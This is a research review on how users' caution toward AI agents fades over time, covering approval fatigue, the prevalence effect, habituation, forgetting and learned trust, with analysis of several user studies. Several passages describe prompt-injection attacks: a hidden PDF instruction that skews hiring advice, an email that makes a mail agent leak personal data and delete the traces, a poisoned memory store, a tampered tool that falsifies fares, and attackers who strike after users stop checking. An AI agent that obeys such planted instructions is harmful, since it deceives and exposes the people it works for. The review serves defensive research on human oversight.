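# Vigilance decay and the durability of security training among users of AI agents

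## Why it matters how long users of AI agents stay careful

Vigilance decay is a decline, over minutes or months, in a person's readiness to notice a rare danger and act on it. Researchers have studied it since the 1940s in people who monitor machines that rarely fail, and it now matters for users of AI agents. An AI agent is a system that uses a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) to carry out tasks for its user, such as running commands or sending email. The user is often the last person who can stop an agent from doing harm. Employers warn and train their staff, and sometimes test them with simulated attacks, but there is little evidence on how long the resulting caution lasts.

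### Agents and approval prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of usage records by the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent given the task "reply to this week's supplier emails" keeps working until the task is done. Its language model makes a plan, calls a tool such as the mail program, reads the result and picks the next step, then repeats the process. Nearly half of the tool calls in the study's sample of outside developers' traffic were for software engineering. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to a later usage report from the company.

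Because some actions are hard to undo, many agents pause and show an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse the next action. Claude Code shows one before every action unless the user changes the settings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that Amazon's Bedrock Agents let the user simply confirm the action in simple cases and, in others, take back control and change the details before anything runs.

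A permission prompt protects users only if they can tell what they would be approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and file systems. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code in that script run. In 80 reports, the user had switched to automatic approval because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Since the paper's sample includes only cases where something went wrong, it can't show how common either problem is among all users.

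Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent's user wants the task finished but must also judge whether each step is safe, foresee its consequences and keep track of a plan that unfolds faster than anyone can read. Laws such as the EU AI Act rely on this kind of human oversight for high-risk systems. The paper's central claim is that extended use of AI wears away the abilities that oversight requires. For agent users, this claim is better treated as a hypothesis than as a finding, because it comes from a position paper and rests largely on research into other kinds of automation and on developers' accounts of their own experience.

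### How a corrupted agent misleads its user

An agent has to read material written by strangers, such as web pages, CVs and incoming mail. Language models do not reliably distinguish this material from the instructions they are supposed to follow, so an attacker can hide instructions in it that the agent may follow. This is called prompt injection. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied attacks of this kind in which the victim is the agent's own user, which they call agent-mediated deception.

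In one example, a job applicant hides an instruction in an invisible layer of a PDF, telling the agent to credit the applicant with a superior education. When a hiring manager asks the agent for the best candidate, it processes the hidden text along with the rest and gives the manager a well-argued recommendation for the wrong person. In another example, an incoming email directs a mail agent to collect personal information from other messages, send it to the attacker in a reply, and then delete both the request and the reply, leaving no sign of the exchange in the user's inbox.

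Attackers can also corrupt an agent's memory or tools, rather than the document it is working on. An attacker can plant a false developer guide in the store of documents that an agent consults as its memory, and the agent then recommends a malicious software package with a plausible name. In a travel-booking case of tool tampering, the description of one ride service contained an instruction to add ten dollars to a competitor's fare, and the agent produced a clear price comparison that included the false fare.

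The closest familiar danger is phishing, in which a fraudulent message tries to trick its recipient into clicking a link or giving up a password. The usual advice is to distrust unexpected messages, which suits phishing because the recipient has an unsolicited message with a sender, a link and an odd request to be suspicious of. An agent's user, however, chose the agent, gave it the task and is waiting for the result. Li and colleagues describe the user's frame of mind as shifting from "Is this safe?" to "Is this done?" A phisher must also fool the person directly, while in agent-mediated deception the attacker corrupts the agent first, and the false information then reaches the user from a source they already trust. Phishing from a colleague's hijacked account also exploits existing trust, but the recipient at least has the fraudulent message in front of them. The manager with the doctored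 CV may never open the file, and would see nothing odd in it if they did.

Li and colleagues accept the value of better technical protection, but argue that agents work in open environments where no safeguard is fully reliable, which leaves the user as an implicit last line of defence. An organisation deciding how much to leave to its users therefore needs to know how quickly their vigilance declines, even if it doubts that people are very good in that role.

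How long users stay careful may also matter to attackers, who gain by waiting if caution fades with uneventful use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both name approval fatigue as a core weakness of confirmation prompts, because users get used to the prompts and approve without looking. It also cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to cause this fatigue or to show a tired reviewer a harmless-looking summary.

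### Trust, calibration and complacency

Psychologists use "vigilance" fairly narrowly. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the ability to monitor the environment and detect rare but critical stimuli. Another review, *The vigilance decrement*, adopts the dictionary meaning of being alertly watchful, especially to avoid danger. Detection alone doesn't protect users of AI agents, because a person can sense that something is wrong and still click "allow". A more useful definition here is the readiness to notice and act on a rare danger, measured by what people do rather than by how careful they say they are.

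Trust is also separate. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines it as the attitude that an agent, which can be a person or an automated system, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour. The two often go together, but a user may trust an agent and still check its work because company rules require it, or distrust it and approve everything because a deadline is an hour away. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. The paper notes that a long run of approvals may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. A log of approvals therefore can't serve as a measure of trust.

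Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. Lee and See plot a person's trust against the system's capability. Calibrated trust falls on the diagonal, with overtrust above it and distrust below. A person's trust can rise and stay calibrated as long as the system's capability rises with it.

Suppose a driver buys a satellite navigation device and checks every route against a map in the first week. By the third month she has found that the device is right about motorways but has twice sent her towards a closed lane near a new housing estate. She now follows it on the motorway without checking and still checks it near the estate. She trusts the device more and checks it less, and she is better calibrated than on the first day, when she doubted good directions. If she also stopped checking near the estate, that would be complacency, which means checking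 a system less than its actual risk warrants. A drop in checking can therefore reflect either better calibration or complacency, depending on where the risk lies. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, reports that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. An office worker with an agent running in another window seems to be in a similar position.

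The driver could easily see the device's mistakes, but an agent's user often can't, because language makes an agent harder to judge. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) sets appropriate reliance, rather than maximum acceptance, as the goal, and notes that an agent can produce confidence, warmth and apparent empathy whether or not it is competent. Users also have few chances to learn from rare attacks. If, for example, one task in a thousand exposes the agent to a hidden malicious instruction, a user who has completed 200 tasks has about an 82% chance (0.999^200) of never having met one, and a user who did meet one may not have noticed. From such experience, users learn how well the agent drafts a letter but almost nothing about how it behaves when someone has tampered with its sources.

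Lee and See use the term "specificity" for the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part or function of a system rather than to the whole. A well-calibrated user would come to trust an agent more with drafting letters, but not with tasks in which it reads strangers' text and can send things out.

Habituation is a separate process in which a response to a signal weakens because the signal is repeated. The standard definition, which Rankin and colleagues gave in 2009 and *Habituation to pain* quotes, excludes cases where the senses or muscles are tired. The response can recover over time. According to Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, habituation can also be tied to the setting in which it developed. It is therefore unclear whether someone who no longer notices the prompts in one program would still notice them in another. A habituated user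 may click through a prompt automatically without trusting the agent any more than before.

### Three time scales

Within a single session, the relevant process is the vigilance decrement, in which people detect less the longer they monitor something without a break. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He had observers watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps and report its occasional double jumps. Hemmerich and colleagues recount that accuracy dropped steeply in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that. How far this applies to agents depends on how people use them. Anthropic found that the median stretch of uninterrupted work by Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and that by early January 2026 the longest 0.1% of stretches lasted more than 45 minutes. Most users thus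 monitor in short spells, unlike Mackworth's observers, though a session made up of many short stretches can still be long.

The way people supervise an agent changes over weeks of use, starting with their first task, and a night's sleep does not reverse the change. Over those weeks, they come to trust the agent more, whether or not the trust is warranted, and its prompts become familiar. Usage records from Anthropic show that experienced users more often let the agent run without approvals but also interrupt it more often, so some of what looks like neglect may be a different way of supervising.

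The months since training are counted from the day of the course or simulated attack. The relevant measure over this period is retention, the share of a training effect that is still measurable after a stated delay. Suppose 40% of staff catch a planted danger before a course, 60% just after it and 45% six months later. The course raised the rate by 20 percentage points, and five of those points remain after six months, so retention is one quarter.

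Fatigue, habituation and forgetting can affect the same person at once. An employee who took a security course in March and started using an agent in May might approve a harmful action two hours into a session in September. She may be tired, she may have stopped reading the prompts after a thousand harmless ones, or she may have forgotten the course. Each cause calls for a different response. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers and training them to recognise fatigue, which would help if she was tired. Rotation would do little if she had forgotten what an attack looks like. A refresher course could remind her, but it may not help much if she no longer reads the prompts.

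### What nobody has yet measured

Li and colleagues tested 303 people in sessions of about 40 minutes on a laboratory platform called HAT-Lab, and describe the result as a snapshot. They call for studies that follow users inside organisations over weeks or months, which could examine vigilance decay and the long-term effects of security training. Their own evidence on training does not show whether its effects last. Among participants who had noticed an attack under the stronger forms of warning, over 90% said they would be more cautious in future, but they said so minutes after the experience and the study did not follow them up.

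Until someone runs those studies, the evidence has to come from several neighbouring fields. Theories of attention and learning predict how caution should fade. Short experiments and usage records cover agent users themselves. Other researchers have measured how people respond to repeated security warnings and how much they retain from security courses. Large employers have run field trials of simulated phishing, in which an organisation sends imitation phishing emails to its own staff. Many of these trials include embedded training, which is teaching material that appears at the moment a person falls for the email. Simulated phishing is one form of seeded test, a harmless imitation of a dangerous event placed in ordinary work to see whether people catch it. Researchers have also studied drivers, baggage screeners and clinicians who have supervised automation for long periods.

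The evidence closest to agents tends to cover short periods or to lack a direct test of whether people catch an attack, while much of the research with long follow-up concerns email, warnings and other machines, so applying it to agents takes some care. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) lists well-established problems that agent approval inherits from older software: few people attend to or understand permission screens when installing a program, they accept consent dialogs that resemble familiar boilerplate, and the effect of a warning depends strongly on its design. It adds a new problem, which is that the action itself may not contain the information a user needs to judge it. For example, sending a spreadsheet to an outside address can be part of the assigned task or a leak, depending on what the agent read ten steps earlier.

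Findings about repetition probably carry over fairly well to users of AI agents, since an approval prompt is a repeated signal like any other, and perhaps a more frequent one than most. Findings about skill carry over less well, so they probably deserve less weight. Someone who has learned to inspect a sender's address may keep that skill or lose it at a measurable rate, but the skill doesn't help when an agent has already read the email, acted on it and deleted it.

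## Why caution fades: five explanations and what each predicts

A once careful user might approve something harmful because of tiredness, habituation or forgetting. She might also do so because harm is too rare for her to expect it, or because a long run of good results has convinced her that the agent is safe. All five causes lead to the same lapse, so researchers can't tell them apart from a log entry showing that someone clicked "allow". They can test for differences in what triggers each cause, how fast it works and what reverses it.

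### Attention wears down during a session

*Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) looks back at the clock test that Mackworth published in 1948. The pointer moved once a second and skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, so about 1% of its movements required a response. Some participants watched for one hour, others watched for two, and a third group did two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them. Participants who watched without a break did not recover from the drop in performance after the first half-hour, but those who took a break recovered completely.

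In one variation, participants also waited for a telephone call. They did worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when the call came after an hour with a message urging them to try harder. This suggests that they still had some ability that they had stopped using. In another variation, a second display showed an aircraft entering a supposed danger zone, where the experimenters had told participants to expect more signals. This made no difference. Shalev concludes that making people more aware of the task's aims doesn't relieve the decrement.

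Psychologists disagree about why detection falls. According to *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, the predominant explanation is that monitoring is hard and uses up a limited supply of attention. The rival view is that monitoring is dull and the mind wanders. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* derives a different remedy from each view, rest if attention has run out and reward if people have disengaged. Mackworth's results partly support both, since a break and an encouraging message each helped. Hemmerich and colleagues also describe an opportunity-cost model, which may suit office work better. In this model, the supply of attention stays constant, but people keep weighing, mostly without noticing, the value of carrying on against that of whatever else they could be doing. For example, a user with an overdue report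 to finish has a good reason to stop watching an agent.

It also matters what gets worse. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of vigilance tasks, separates sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a dangerous event from a harmless one, from the criterion, which is how much evidence she wants before she reports danger. A user may see that a command would delete a folder as clearly at 5 p.m. as at 9 a.m., yet need more convincing before she stops it. Hemmerich and colleagues report that one study linked the decline in vigilance to a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses of attention, but that later work with the same method confirmed only the stricter criterion and the lapses.

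It is doubtful how much of this applies to agents. The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that the decrement is mostly a product of laboratory experiments, which make people do dull monitoring tasks. Hemmerich and colleagues think it also occurs outside the laboratory, and point to declines in drivers and in military surveillance. But they also cite a mammography study in which sensitivity didn't fall with time, and evidence that people do better when they control the pace, as an agent's user does when a prompt waits for her answer. If the decrement is why caution fades, the clearest prediction is that users will do worse late in a long session and recover after a break. The decrement would not explain why a user is less careful at the start of a workday in her sixth week than she was in her first.

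### Rare dangers are easier to miss

Rarity alone makes people miss more targets, even in searches that last only a few seconds. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, using a search task like baggage screening. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

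The loss may be much larger for the rarest dangers. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by players of a game who looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. One attack per thousand agent tasks would fall in the second range, although a hidden instruction has little in common with an illegal item in a suitcase.

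*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Low prevalence shifted the criterion strongly towards answering "nothing there" (a standardised effect of 1.80; psychologists usually call 0.8 large) but had no reliable effect on sensitivity. The true shift is probably smaller, because the less precise studies found larger effects, a common sign of publication bias. The analysis also lacked usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects.

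Part of this shift is sensible. At a prevalence of 1%, harmless cases outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, someone who wants to minimize total harm should be as willing to raise the alarm as she would be if prevalence were 50% and both mistakes were equally harmful. If a miss does less harm than that, she should be more reluctant. The shift is a problem when misses are that harmful and people become more reluctant anyway.

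Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, looked for the same effect in office work. Each participant handled 300 emails in a simulated clerical job, and 3, 15 or 60 of them (1%, 5% or 20%) were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. This implies that as automated defences remove more attacks, people become more likely to miss the ones that remain, which Sawyer and Hancock call a "prevalence paradox". The defences still help overall. With the miss rates from Wolfe's experiment, people doing 1,000 searches miss 35 of 500 targets at 50% prevalence and 3 of 10 at 1%. But an organisation that counts on its staff to stop whatever gets past the filter is relying on them when they are most likely to miss an attack.

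Whether agent users grow less cautious depends heavily on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted further when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, perhaps because they were repeatedly told there had been nothing to find. In some classification tasks without feedback, the opposite happens, and people start counting milder cases as members of a category that has become rare. Agent users aren't explicitly told whether an approval was right, but they may take it as confirmation when nothing goes wrong afterward.

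The obvious remedy is to make targets more common. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven manipulations and that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, though they also increased false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) added trials with feedback to a search for a letter T among Ls. For 50 participants, the added trials were scattered through the search and all contained a target. For another 52, they came in a single block and half contained a target. Both groups found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. In a later experiment, people searched for both T and O, and the benefit depended on how often each letter appeared as a target in the added trials. If the same is true of people using AI agents,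 seeded tests that use doctored CVs may do little to help a user spot a tampered price comparison.

The prevalence effect and the vigilance decrement may share a cause. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 60 people at 10% and 50% prevalence and attributes most of the misses to drifting attention. The two explanations still predict different results for a rested user at the start of the day. If rarity is the problem, she should already be missing targets, provided she has learned how rare they are.

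### Familiar prompts stop registering

Habituation depends on repetition, whether or not the signal ever means anything, while the prevalence effect depends on what share of events are dangerous. Rankin and colleagues list habituation's usual features. The response fades faster when the signal is more frequent or weaker. It recovers if the signal stops for a while, but fades more quickly when the repetition starts again. Some of the fading carries over to similar signals. A strong, different stimulus can bring back the response to the original signal.

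Habituation predicts that a user who sees 200 prompts a day will miss a larger share of harmful actions than one who sees 20, even if one action in every 100 is harmful for both. The prevalence effect doesn't predict this difference. If habituation is the cause, a new layout or colour should restore some attention, at least until it becomes familiar, and experiments on repeated security warnings have tried such changes. Asking users what a prompt said may also help distinguish habituation from trust in the agent. A habituated user probably can't answer, but someone who trusts the agent may have read the prompt and decided to approve it.

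### Training fades with time

Hermann Ebbinghaus began the experimental study of forgetting in the 1880s by memorising lists of nonsense syllables and measuring how much effort he saved when he relearned them later. Most of the loss came within the first day, and the rest came much more slowly.

A simple formula for retention is R(t) = exp(-t/S), where t is the time since training and S, the stability of the memory, is the time it takes for retention to fall to about 37%. In the earlier example, where a quarter of a course's effect remained after six months, S is about 4.3 months (6/ln 4). The formula then gives retention of 79% after one month, 50% after three and 6% after a year. It assumes that people lose the same fraction of what remains every month, but in Ebbinghaus's data that fraction shrank over time. Fitting the formula to the first few weeks after a course therefore tends to underestimate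 what people still know much later. Researchers can estimate realistic values of S from follow-up tests of security training.

Practice sessions usually work better when they are spaced apart, which psychologists call the spacing effect. A common explanation is that recalling something half forgotten takes effort, and the effort strengthens the memory, while immediate repetition takes little. In the formula, a refresher resets t to zero, and a well-timed one also raises S. Suppose a refresher after three months restores the full effect. Three months later, retention is 50% if S has stayed the same and 71% if the refresher has doubled it. Without a refresher, it would be 25%.

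Forgetting depends on how much time has passed since training, not on how many prompts the user has seen. A user can also forget how to recognise an attack without changing their opinion of the agent.

### Experience teaches trust

Learned trust differs from the other explanations because it is an inference from evidence, and a short calculation shows how a sensible person could make it. Suppose a new user expects 2% of an agent's actions to be harmful. A Beta distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a proportion, can represent her belief as Beta(1, 49). This has an average of 1/50 and is roughly the view of someone who has seen one harmful action and 49 harmless ones. Each action that seems harmless adds one to the second number, so after n of them her belief is Beta(1, 49 + n) and she expects a harm rate of 1/(50 + n).

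Now suppose that checking an action takes 20 seconds and catches half of the harmful ones, and that she loses five hours, or 18,000 seconds, to each harmful action she misses. If p is the probability of harm, a check saves p × 0.5 × 18,000 = 9,000p seconds on average. It saves more time than it takes only when p is above 20/9,000, or about 0.22%. On the first day, a check saves an expected 180 seconds, nine times as long as it takes. The expected saving falls to 60 seconds after 100 clean actions and to 20 seconds after 400, and from then on checking takes more time than it saves. Someone who approves 40 actions a day reaches that point in two working weeks.

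The stopping point depends on how often a check catches harmful actions and how long it takes. With the other figures unchanged, a check that catches only one harmful action in ten stops being worthwhile after 40 clean actions, while one that takes five seconds remains worthwhile for 1,750. An organisation could therefore keep people checking for longer by making prompts quicker and easier to judge, without changing anyone's attitude to risk.

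If the user catches one harmful action after 400 clean ones, her belief becomes Beta(2, 449) and her estimate of the rate of harmful actions doubles to 0.44%. Checking is then worthwhile for about another 450 clean actions. Studies of complacency with other automation can help show whether people adjust their checking in this way.

### Unnoticed harm and patient attackers

The calculation treats every action that seems harmless as harmless. Suppose 0.5% of actions are harmful, more than twice the rate that makes checking worthwhile. A user who checks everything but catches only half of the harm will notice a problem in 0.25% of actions, so she has about a 37% chance of noticing none in 400 (0.9975^400). By then she will have missed about one harmful action, on average, and counted it as evidence of safety. If she allowed for her own misses, each action that seemed harmless would be only about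 half as much evidence of safety, and she would keep checking for about 800 actions instead of 400. Once she stops, she notices only the harm that becomes apparent without checking, so the growing record of good behaviour contains very little information.

A single tally also mixes safe work with risky work. If the agent had read strangers' text before only 20 of those 400 actions, her estimate for that kind of action should still be 1/70, or 1.4%. Checking such an action would save more than two minutes on average.

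The calculation also fails against attackers, because it assumes that harm occurs by chance at a constant rate, as machine faults might. Someone who controls a tool that the agent uses can let it work properly for 500 actions and then strike, when the user's estimate has fallen to 0.18% and she has stopped looking. A long clean run can't rule this out, because a patient attacker would have produced the same run. One defence is to keep checking a random share of actions, however long the clean run.

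### When many users check less

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of occasional checking in a model of users and AI developers, and defines trust as checking less often. It mainly uses evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that earn more spread because people copy them. Developers in the model make either safe systems, which cost more, or unsafe ones, for which they pay a penalty. Some users always adopt the system without checking, and some never adopt it. A third type checks every round and adopts only if the developer behaved well in the previous one. A fourth starts the same way but checks only occasionally after several safe rounds in a row. The fifth gives up on a developer after several unsafe rounds and occasionally checks whether it has improved.

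In one version of the model, each user meets the same developer for ten rounds. The developer gains 4 points a round from adoption, and loses 0.5 for making the system safe or 0.1 as a penalty if it is unsafe. If no user checks, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 points a round and a safe one earns 3.5, so unsafe systems spread. If all users check, they abandon the unsafe developer after one round and its average falls to 0.39 points a round. These payoffs imply that, when nobody refuses the product outright, unsafe development earns more than safe development only if more than about 89% of users never check, so roughly one user in nine can protect the rest by checking.

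Each user, however, would rather leave the checking to others. With a safe developer, a user who checks every round for three rounds and then a quarter of the time makes 4.75 checks in ten rounds on average. She loses points for each check, while a user who never checks loses none. When the simulation deducts few points per check, the population stays vigilant and developers stay safe. At 0.5 points per check, the population cycles as users stop checking because the systems are safe, developers take advantage, and vigilant strategies return. At 1 point per check, users stop checking, developers turn to unsafe systems, and users eventually abandon the product.

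Bashir and colleagues identify three simple long-run outcomes. Developers may make unsafe systems that nobody adopts, unsafe systems that people adopt anyway, or safe systems that are widely used. People keep using unsafe systems only if they are better off with them than with no system at all. The safe outcome is stable when the penalty is greater than the cost of safety. In further simulations, users learned by trial and error instead of copying others. Safety then survived higher checking costs because some users kept trying the vigilant strategies.

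The model is about developers, and it leaves out the two things that undermined the simpler calculation. In the model, each developer is either safe or unsafe throughout, so none behaves well for three rounds to win trust and then cheats. A check also always reveals what the developer did, which agent users can't count on. The incentive problem probably applies to agent users too. If one employee's report of a tampered tool protects the whole office, she does the work of checking and her colleagues share the benefit.

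### Telling the causes apart

In practice the remedies overlap. A simulated attack makes attacks more frequent, exposes the people who fall for it to a failure they can see, and may include refresher training, so an improvement afterwards doesn't show which of these caused it. Comparisons that change one thing at a time are more informative. Redesigning a prompt without changing its content should help a user who has become habituated to it, but it gives a user who trusts the agent no reason to trust it less. A user who returns from three months' leave should notice prompts again, but she should remember her training less well and trust the agent about as much as before. If users who were never trained also become less vigilant, forgotten training can't be the cause.

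| Explanation | What brings on the decline | What should restore caution | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Time spent monitoring without a break | Rest, or for a short while encouragement or reward | A reminder of what to look for |
| Prevalence effect | A very low share of harmful actions | More frequent targets that resemble the real danger | A break, if targets stay rare |
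| Habituation | Many repetitions of the same prompt | A changed signal, or a period without it | A refresher on how attacks work |
| Forgetting | Time since training | A refresher, preferably after a gap | A redesigned prompt with the same content |
| Learned trust | A long run of actions that seem harmless | A noticed failure | Rest, or a redesigned prompt |

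## Experiments with agent users, from one session to one week

Most experiments on people who use AI agents last less than an hour. They can measure how many people notice an attack, how much a warning helps while it is on the screen, and whether people get worse as a session goes on. One related experiment lasted a week, but it tested conversation with an AI, not supervision of an agent.

### Attacks that people miss in 40 minutes

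Li and colleagues recruited the 303 participants for their HAT-Lab experiment through Prolific, where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Nearly nine in ten had a degree, and about half used language models every day. Each participant did three of nine tasks with an agent, such as picking the best job candidate, answering email, writing a medical report or choosing transport for a trip. A short tutorial encouraged them to concentrate on the work. Every task contained an attack on the agent, and the attacks succeeded 98.9% of the time in trial runs. The researchers then asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output and, if so, what it was.

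Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning: a disclaimer shown once at the start, a reminder with every reply from the agent, or an alert that interrupted the work when the agent produced suspicious output and stayed until the participant acknowledged it. Participants answered "yes" or "unsure" 8.6% of the time with the disclaimer, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert. They described the attack correctly less often, 2.7% of the time with the disclaimer and 17.2% with the alert. Only 24% of the people who got the disclaimer confirmed noticing it.

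The paper reports inconsistent group sizes. The text describes balanced groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but the tables list 183, 60 and 60. The overall rate of 14.1% fits only the tables, since balanced groups would give about 17.8%. The paper also reports that 85 participants perceived an attack, which is 28% of the sample and higher than the rate in any of the three groups.

These numbers make sense if the percentages count tasks rather than people. In that case, the 183 people with the disclaimer did 549 tasks and noticed something in 47 of them (8.6%), while the other two groups did 180 tasks each and noticed something in 36 and 45 of them. The paper's headline claim that only 8.6% of participants perceived the attacks then understates the share who noticed at least one, because each person had three chances.

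The reminder and the alert both did clearly better than the disclaimer, but the difference between the reminder and the alert is only nine tasks out of 180, which could easily be chance. The unequal groups also raise a doubt about the random assignment that the text describes. If many people in the disclaimer group took part at a different time, for example, the groups may have differed in more than the warning they saw.

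HAT-Lab included an attack in every task, so it can't show how often people become suspicious of an agent that is working properly. Without that false-alarm rate, the higher score with the alert could mean that participants recognized attacks better or that they were just more willing to say "unsure". Correct descriptions also rose with the alert, which suggests that it did more than make people more suspicious. The prevalence effect suggests that participants would miss a larger share of attacks if attacks were rare.

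The alert helped most where the output was easy to check. Compared with the disclaimer, it raised the share of people who noticed something from 6.3% to 40% in the cover-letter task and from 9.8% to 50% in the web-search task. In the travel and email tasks, where participants would have had to check fares or read through messages, the share rose only to 15% in both, from 7.9% and 9.3% respectively. If the 60 people who saw the alert were spread evenly over the tasks, each alert figure is based on about 20 people, so 15% is about three people. The pattern still agrees with the earlier calculation, in which people have less reason to check when checking takes longer or catches less.

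Li and colleagues also argue that experts are more susceptible than other users. With the disclaimer, people with advanced technical skills noticed something in 6.8% of tasks, compared with 9.6% for everyone else. That works out to 14 of 207 tasks and 33 of 342, a difference that could be due to chance.

Participants' accounts of their own caution barely predicted whether they would notice attacks. About three-quarters said beforehand that they often or always double-checked AI output, and they noticed attacks at almost the same rate as the rest (8.3% against 8.2%). Participants who reported low trust in the agent's output during a task noticed attacks more often than those who reported higher trust (23.2% against 7.0%). However, participants rated their trust after the task, so some may have trusted the output less because they had already seen something odd.

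### More trust after a missed attack

Some participants trusted agents more after HAT-Lab than before. Among people who had noticed nothing, those who had seen the reminder or the alert were more likely to report increased trust than those who had seen neither. One IT professional wrote that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Li and colleagues think that people take a visible warning as a sign of a well-made system.

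A teacher who took part said they used to think AI needed checking two or three times, "but this was just fine". Every task in the experiment had contained an attack. The teacher made the mistake described earlier, counting unnoticed harm as evidence of safety. Li and colleagues call this vigilance degradation and list it among six habits of thought that make users easier to deceive. Their evidence for it comes from remarks like the teacher's rather than a measured fall in detection.

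Among people who had noticed an attack, over 90% of those in the reminder and alert groups said they would be more cautious. Li and colleagues conclude that experiencing a simulated attack changes behaviour in a way that abstract warnings can't, and propose using HAT-Lab as a "security flight simulator" for training. They don't have the evidence for that conclusion, because the figure only measures what people said they intended to do. It comes from one question at the end of the session, with the answers "yes", "no" and "unsure". By then, participants had learned from the questionnaires about individual tasks that someone had manipulated the agent's output, so "yes" was the obvious answer. The question also relied on the same kind of self-report that had failed to predict who would notice an attack.

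The 90% figure is also a poor basis for a claim about training because it covers only people who perceived an attack, although the paper's introduction applies it to "deceived users". It covers at most 36 people who had seen the reminder and 45 who had seen the alert, all of whom had noticed something without being taught. An employer would mainly want to train the people who noticed nothing.

A noticed failure may well make people more careful for a while. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code with a hidden defect, or code that visibly failed its checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures, but they often missed the hidden defects and remained confident in their judgement, sometimes after running generic checks that could not have revealed the problem.

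Before that experiment, the same researchers interviewed 12 regular AI users. One described what happens after seeing the system do a good job: "then I become mindless". Another recalled that an AI had cited an article that didn't exist, which "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to check more. Both remarks fit the learned-trust explanation, but Dissanayake and colleagues note that the interviews did not establish whether the renewed care lasts beyond the failure that prompted it.

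### One dangerous command among many prompts

The best direct evidence of decline within a session comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which describes an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor to do coding work. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. In this seeded test, only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation was about.

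Testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automated check, a classifier that reviews an agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more earlier prompts. The classifier performed equally well throughout a session, which suggests that the later commands weren't simply harder to recognise.

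People added little to the automated check. They refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that it let through (about 5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (15%). The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. An organisation that uses staff as a second check behind such a classifier should therefore not expect them to catch the dangerous commands it misses at the overall rate of 13.6%.

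The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with vigilance decay, but it could also reflect differences between the people tested early and those tested late. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so no one's early performance can be compared with their later performance. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the test at random. People who click quickly also get through more prompts in the same time, so they may be overrepresented among those tested late.

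The published fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% could occur without anyone becoming less vigilant. Suppose that, throughout the session, half the testers read every prompt carefully and catch 29% of dangerous commands, while the other half click quickly and catch 5%. An early test that reaches both groups equally would find a rate of 17%. If the careful testers finish before their fiftieth prompt, a later test would reach only the quick ones and find a rate of 5%.

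Choosing the position at random would not fully solve this problem, because a careful tester assigned a test at the sixtieth prompt might never reach it. A fair comparison would use only sessions that went past 50 prompts and compare testers who happened to get the dangerous command early with those who got it late. Anthropic may have the data to do this. The decline would be explained by who reaches the later prompts if the early group also caught about 5%, whereas a rate of about 17% in that group would mean that testers got worse as their sessions went on.

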